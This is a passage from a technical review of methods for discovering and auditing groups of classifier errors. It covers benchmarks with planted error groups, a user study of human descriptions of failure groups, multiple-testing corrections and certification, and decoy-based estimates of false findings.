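where y and y′ are the true labels, p and p′ the predicted probabilities, and x and x′ the features of the two images. The first factor is large when the network makes the same confident mistake on both images. The auditor therefore gathers mistakes together by design, and it cannot place a new image in a group until someone has labelled it. The share also comes from a weak network. A stronger one makes fewer errors, and those that remain could be either more or less concentrated.

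Such patterns do not seem to carry over well from one classifier to another. Chen and colleagues used HiBug2 to compare three models on five classes of bear from ImageNet. They counted the combinations of three tags on which a model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below its average, and found 1,086 for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model that links images with text. Among the worst tenth of the combinations, the average overlap between the three models was only 31%. These counts do not show what share of the errors follows a pattern, because one misclassified image can belong to dozens of combinations. Some small groups will also have low accuracy by chance.

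Other searches have found groups that an attribute list would have missed. Yu and colleagues audited a network that recognises blond hair in CelebA images. For people without blond hair, its accuracy was 98.2% overall but 75.7% in a group the auditor found. The sampled images from that group all showed women in photographs with a vintage look, which is not one of CelebA's 40 attributes. For blond people, accuracy was 76.4% overall but 33.8% in the group the auditor found, where the sampled images all showed men. On chest X-rays of healthy patients, accuracy was 91.0% overall but 63.3% in a group whose sampled images were all side views.

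### What planted groups leave out

These benchmarks cannot test the claim that real errors are usually easy to identify. Researchers plant only groups they can name, because they have to define a group before they can plant it. A discovery rate of 88% means an auditor found 88% of the nameable groups in the test. The rate excludes errors with no short description, so it would be the same whether such errors made up 5% or 95% of a real classifier's errors.

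The planted groups are also more conspicuous than most real ones. In SpotCheck, a group defined by a square and four other features makes up about 6% of the images with squares, and the classifier gets nearly all of it wrong. If this is the only planted group, the classifier misclassifies about another 1% of the images with squares. About 87% of all misclassified images with squares would then belong to the planted group, so simply listing them would count as a discovery without any search.

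Milder methods of planting error groups mostly failed. Plumb and colleagues tried leaving the chosen groups out of the training data, but this did not produce the intended weaknesses in any of 50 configurations. Mislabelling 30% of a group's images worked in five of the 50. They therefore mislabelled every image in a group, which they think is unlikely to happen in practice. They leave open whether planted groups resemble natural ones.

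Zhang and colleagues used errors that models had made on their own, which is closer to real conditions. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 photographs. Three computer-vision researchers studied the errors and defined 42 groups, such as dumpsters that look like trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these groups. Before scoring any auditor, the team replaced the model's output with the correct answer wherever an error belonged to none of the groups. This made the scores easier to interpret, but it also removed the errors that nobody had been able to name.

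Even among nameable errors, the class of rules affected how many error groups an auditor found. On the object-detection part of this benchmark, HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags. A language model judged that 36% of the combinations related to one of the experts' groups, and that together they covered 71% of those groups. The team's own auditor, GH-ESD, tests full sentences such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Separate tags for "bicycle", "occluded" and "person" would not specify which object is hiding the other. GH-ESD covered 90% of the groups with only 102 sentences, 74% of which were relevant.

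Defenders of these methods can reply that nameable groups are the ones developers can act on. A developer who knows that a classifier fails on white teddy bears can collect more pictures of them or warn users. Chen and colleagues tested this on the bear classes by adding 500 training images, 10% of the original number. The ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.7% when the added images were chosen at random, and to 83.9% when they matched HiBug2's worst groups.

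An auditor can also use the description of an error group to find errors that the audit set did not contain. Chen and colleagues replaced one tag in a known error group with a similar tag and tested the classifier on images matching the new description. Performance was 7.6% below the overall level. When a GPT model proposed difficult combinations of tags without information about the classifier, performance on them was 18.4% below the overall level. General knowledge of what makes images hard to tell apart is therefore enough to predict some weaknesses.

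Zhang and colleagues report a larger gain in a bicycle detector. Further training on all available bicycle images raised its average precision from 27.2 to 28.6, while training that gave extra weight to bicycles partly hidden by people raised it to 33.6. The two versions also used different training objectives, so the choice of images may not explain the whole difference.

The reply is a good reason to use these auditors, but it does not show how many errors they miss. Some repairs also do not depend on a description, such as the retraining in the 2018 face experiment, which did not require anyone to name the affected group.

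## Whether the groups found are real

Outside benchmarks such as SpotCheck, nobody can calculate what share of the groups returned by an auditor are false discoveries. A group's high error rate may be due to chance, or the group may contain only the failures from a larger group on which the classifier does well.

### Groups made only of failures

The example of zebras with people from Plumb and colleagues illustrates the second problem. Suppose the audit set contains 200 such images, and the classifier gets 180 right and 20 wrong. An auditor that looks for high losses returns only the 20 it got wrong. These images clearly belong together, and their error rate is 100%. A developer who labels them "zebras with people" would conclude that the classifier always fails on such images, although it fails on one in ten. If its accuracy on all animals is 85%, it does better than average on zebras with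 people.

Testing the group on new images does not always expose the mistake. If the auditor's rule uses the true label and the prediction, as Domino's does, it can also pick out the failures among new images, so the error rate will stay high. To avoid this, the developer has to select new images by the description alone.

### A test of people's descriptions

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, ran this check on descriptions that people wrote. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in MS-COCO photographs and planted no errors. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they compared the top four groups from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot with four groups of randomly chosen mistakes. Every image contained the object, so an error meant the network had missed it.

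The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 of the 60 groups, four from each source, without knowing which group came from which source. For each group, the participant looked at 20 images with the errors marked, wrote one description of where the network does badly, and selected the images that matched the description. Three people described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

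To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank images of the object by similarity to the text. They inspected up to 80 of the most similar images and kept up to 40 that fitted the description, without knowing its source or the network's error rate on the images. They excluded descriptions with fewer than 15 fitting images, leaving 136. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on the kept images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a reference sample of the 100 images most similar to the object's name.

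| | Random mistakes | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Images fitting the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the descriptions were correct. Domino did significantly better than random mistakes, but PlaneSpot did not. The statistical tests treated each description as a separate observation, although each person wrote 12, so the evidence for Domino's advantage is probably somewhat weaker than it appears.

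Participants found Domino and PlaneSpot groups easier to describe than random mistakes. But a description that fitted more of a group's images was not significantly more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of these groups. The correlation between the number of fitting images and correctness was 0.06. With fewer than 90 descriptions, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely. Johnson and colleagues suggest that, as in the zebra example, auditors select for errors and so return an unrepresentative sample of a group that people can easily recognise.

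People also described the same images differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, such as one described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed. The instructions may explain part of this disagreement, because they asked for a single idea and participants may have chosen different parts of a mixed group. In a pilot that allowed free descriptions, people often combined two ideas, such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal.

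### What to compare a group with

The share of correct descriptions also depends on which images a group is compared with. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views highest, and these are easier for the network. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the reference images but in only 58% of all broccoli images. A group of broccoli images with 62% accuracy would therefore count as a failure compared with the reference images, but as better than average compared with the whole class.

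Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis, comparing each group with the whole class, and found that only 37% of descriptions were correct. When they also changed the search to favour images that fitted the description better than the object's name alone, the figure rose to 68%. Domino still did better than PlaneSpot, and PlaneSpot better than random mistakes. In a smaller trial with five descriptions, the network's accuracy on images that truly fitted the description was 47% with the original search and 30% with the changed one. How badly the classifier does on a group therefore depends on which fitting images the auditor finds, as well as on the description.

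An auditor can avoid this problem by deciding whether each example fits the group. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, used a language model to do this for text. They tested the method on 26 groups that were already labelled, such as comments that mention Muslims. Text classifiers did significantly worse on seven of these groups, and the method identified all seven. It also wrongly flagged comments about gay people in a hate-speech dataset, where it estimated the classifier's accuracy at 63.8% when the true figure was 70.6%. Labelling 6,000 comments for one group cost between $0.26 and $9.56, depending on the settings, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

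Zhang and colleagues check instead whether errors become more common as images fit a description more closely. A vision-language model scores each object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits a description such as "bicycle at night". The auditor sorts the objects by score, fits a line to the errors within a sliding window, and keeps the description if the steepest slope is above 0.2. This can remove descriptions that the model matched to the wrong objects. But because the auditor fits many short lines, the steepest may exceed 0.2 by chance.

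### A thousand candidate groups

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 groups, and the classifier's true error rate is 10% in all of them. Testing each group at the 5% level will wrongly flag about 50 of them. If each group has 100 images and the groups do not overlap, the worst group will typically show an error rate of about 21%, but its expected error rate on new images is still 10%. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes this "winner's curse" in clinical trials, where a group of patients chosen for its extreme result looks, on average, more extreme than it is.

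Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 groups really do have a higher error rate. The auditor splits the data in half, and a test at the 5% level on one half has an 80% chance of detecting each of the 20. The remedy has three steps:

1. Search the first half. The tests flag about 16 of the 20 real groups and 49 of the other 980, so three-quarters of the 65 flags are false.
2. Fix the definitions of these 65 groups and test them on the second half. Without further correction, about 13 real groups and two false ones pass.
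3. Correct for the 65 tests in the second half.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each group needs a p-value below 0.05/65, or about 0.0008. This keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%, but only about four real groups pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false flags, called the false discovery rate. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most qr/65, where q is the chosen limit. All groups up to that rank pass. With q = 0.10, the eleventh p-value must be at most 0.017. In the example, about ten real groups and one false one pass.

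If the auditor fixed the list of 1,000 groups before looking at any errors, splitting is unnecessary. The table uses a normal approximation to compare the approaches.

| Method | Real groups reported | False groups reported |
|---|---|---|
| First half only, no correction | 16 | 49 |
| Split, Bonferroni for 65 groups | 4 | Fewer than 0.1 |
| Split, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 10 | 1 |
| All data, Bonferroni for 1,000 groups | 7 | Fewer than 0.1 |
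| All data, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 14 | 2 |

An auditor who uses all the data finds more real groups here, despite having to correct for more tests. But many auditors form their groups by looking at the errors, so they have no fixed list to correct for. Splitting the data still works then. *Chiseling* (2025) describes splitting as essentially assumption-free but wasteful of information, and proposes an interactive method that did better in experiments under similarly weak assumptions.

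### Flagging and certifying

Cherian and Candès distinguish flagging a harmed group from certifying that a group is safe. They consider a false certificate more serious than a false flag, so they use a stricter standard for certificates.

Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to flag groups. On the COMPAS data, with a 10% limit on false discoveries, they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for unusually high false positive rates. Earlier analyses had found the disparity among African-American defendants. Cherian and Candès traced it to the younger members of that group and found that it affected young defendants more generally. For infinite classes of groups, they recommend fitting a regression tree to half of the data and testing its branches on the other half.

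For certificates, the goal is bounds that hold for every group at once. The auditor draws many new samples from the audit set, with replacement, and measures how far each group's error rate moves from its original value. The auditor scales these changes so that small, erratic groups do not dominate, and records the largest scaled change in each sample. The value that this largest change exceeds in only 5% of samples gives a margin of error for all groups together. The error rates of overlapping groups tend to change together, and accounting for this makes the method more powerful than the Bonferroni correction.

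Certificates require a lot of data. In one simulation, the method certified 14.5% of the groups that met the standard with 100 examples, and 71% with 1,600. In a small audit, a missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of a fault. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) develop other tests for each group and also use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to combine them.

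### Estimating false findings with decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, estimate the number of false findings by adding decoys to the search. They tested their method, JANUS, only on a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The auditor starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares the model's error rates on examples with and without each property. To make a decoy, the auditor shuffles one property's yes and no labels among the examples. The group labeled "yes" stays the same size but loses any real connection with the errors.

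If L real properties and K decoys enter the search, and R real properties and D decoys show a difference above some threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

(L/K) · D / R.

For instance, if five of 41 properties and one of 100 decoys pass, the estimate is 0.41 × 1/5, or about 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. It then checks the selected properties on held-out examples, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

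The researchers tested a model on 160 questions about linked tables, some of which they made harder by requiring more lookups. The model erred on 65% of the harder questions and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them related to the extra lookups. On samples from two public benchmarks, it confirmed none, although a conventional search found groups with error rates of up to 93%. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, a property that seemed to change the error rate by 36 percentage points changed it by only five on held-out examples.

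The decoys showed no advantage over standard tests. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected the same six patterns and gave fewer false reports when the researchers shuffled the errors to remove every real pattern. With the settings for one public benchmark, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to about 4%.

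Repantis and colleagues also planted a single real pattern in simulated data. When the pattern raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed it in fewer than 10% of runs. The increase had to be about 36 to 47 points, depending on the audit, for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of runs. The lack of confirmed patterns on the benchmarks therefore does not show that the model's errors were random.

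### Counting failures

Even confirmed groups are hard to count, because they may overlap or share a cause. Cherian and Candès looked for groups in which a high-risk label from COMPAS was less reliable than average, and they flagged women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may reflect one problem.

Chen and colleagues note that error groups have no ground truth, because people define and label the attributes of the same images in different ways. To test whether groups that HiBug2 lists separately are separate faults, they trained a ResNet-18 further on 20 new images of white, sitting teddy bears and measured its accuracy on three kinds of data.

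| Validation images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Error groups sharing one of these tags | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Error groups sharing neither tag | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The repair also helped the overlapping groups, so Chen and colleagues conclude that error groups are not distinct bugs. The 1,086 tag combinations they counted for a ResNet-18 could come from far fewer faults. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline in the last row to overfitting on the new images. This was a single repair, and the figures in the first row would fit a group of only 16 images. They also did not compare the repair with training on 20 random teddy bear images, which might have helped the overlapping groups too.

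The choice of measure can favour either a longer or a shorter list of failures. Konforti and colleagues scored CB-SLICE by how uniform its groups were, and acknowledge that this can reward many small groups over a few large ones. They prefer this measure because small groups can expose distinct failures within a broader failure. Another common measure, completeness, can favour fewer, larger groups because it is highest when the auditor keeps all images of a known error group together.

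Research on language models has had similar trouble with categories of failure. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), raters agreed closely on whether an answer was wrong, with a kappa of 0.85 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.05 to 0.35 when they judged whether a failure belonged to a particular category. Half of all failures fitted more than one category, and swapping the order of two tests changed the share of the most common category for 11 of 12 models. Part of the disagreement came from differences in the instructions. When the model that sorted the failures received the same instructions as the human raters, its agreement with one of them rose to 0.64 on the cases it could classify.

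Developers can avoid some of these problems by counting errors instead of groups. On new data, they can measure what share of all errors falls in at least one confirmed group and what share of all inputs those groups contain. Neither share changes if a group is split in two.

### Three meanings of "identifiable"

Errors can be called identifiable if a rule predicts them on new inputs, if a person can describe where they occur, or if a developer can repair them. Errors that meet one of these criteria do not necessarily meet the others.

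In the zebra example, a person can describe the returned images perfectly, but the description does not predict errors. The same happened in the user study, where 40% of the descriptions that fitted most of a group's images were wrong about the network. The giraffes in the pilot study suggest that a rule can also predict errors when no single idea describes the images it selects, as it would if a network missed both silhouetted giraffes and giraffes next to striped animals.

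Errors that are predictable and easy to describe may still be hard to fix. A detector may regularly miss cars that are almost completely hidden, and more training cannot supply information that is missing from the image. Chen and colleagues found that the worst groups of four object detectors overlapped by 86% on average, which they attribute to the difficulty of the task. A fix can also extend beyond the group described, as when training on white, sitting teddy bears improved accuracy on groups that nobody had targeted.

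Kim and colleagues' claim that errors are efficiently identifiable is about whether a simple rule can predict them. The many wrong descriptions in the user study do not refute it, since a rule may predict errors that people describe badly. A successful repair does not confirm it either, because retraining can correct errors that no simple rule would have predicted.
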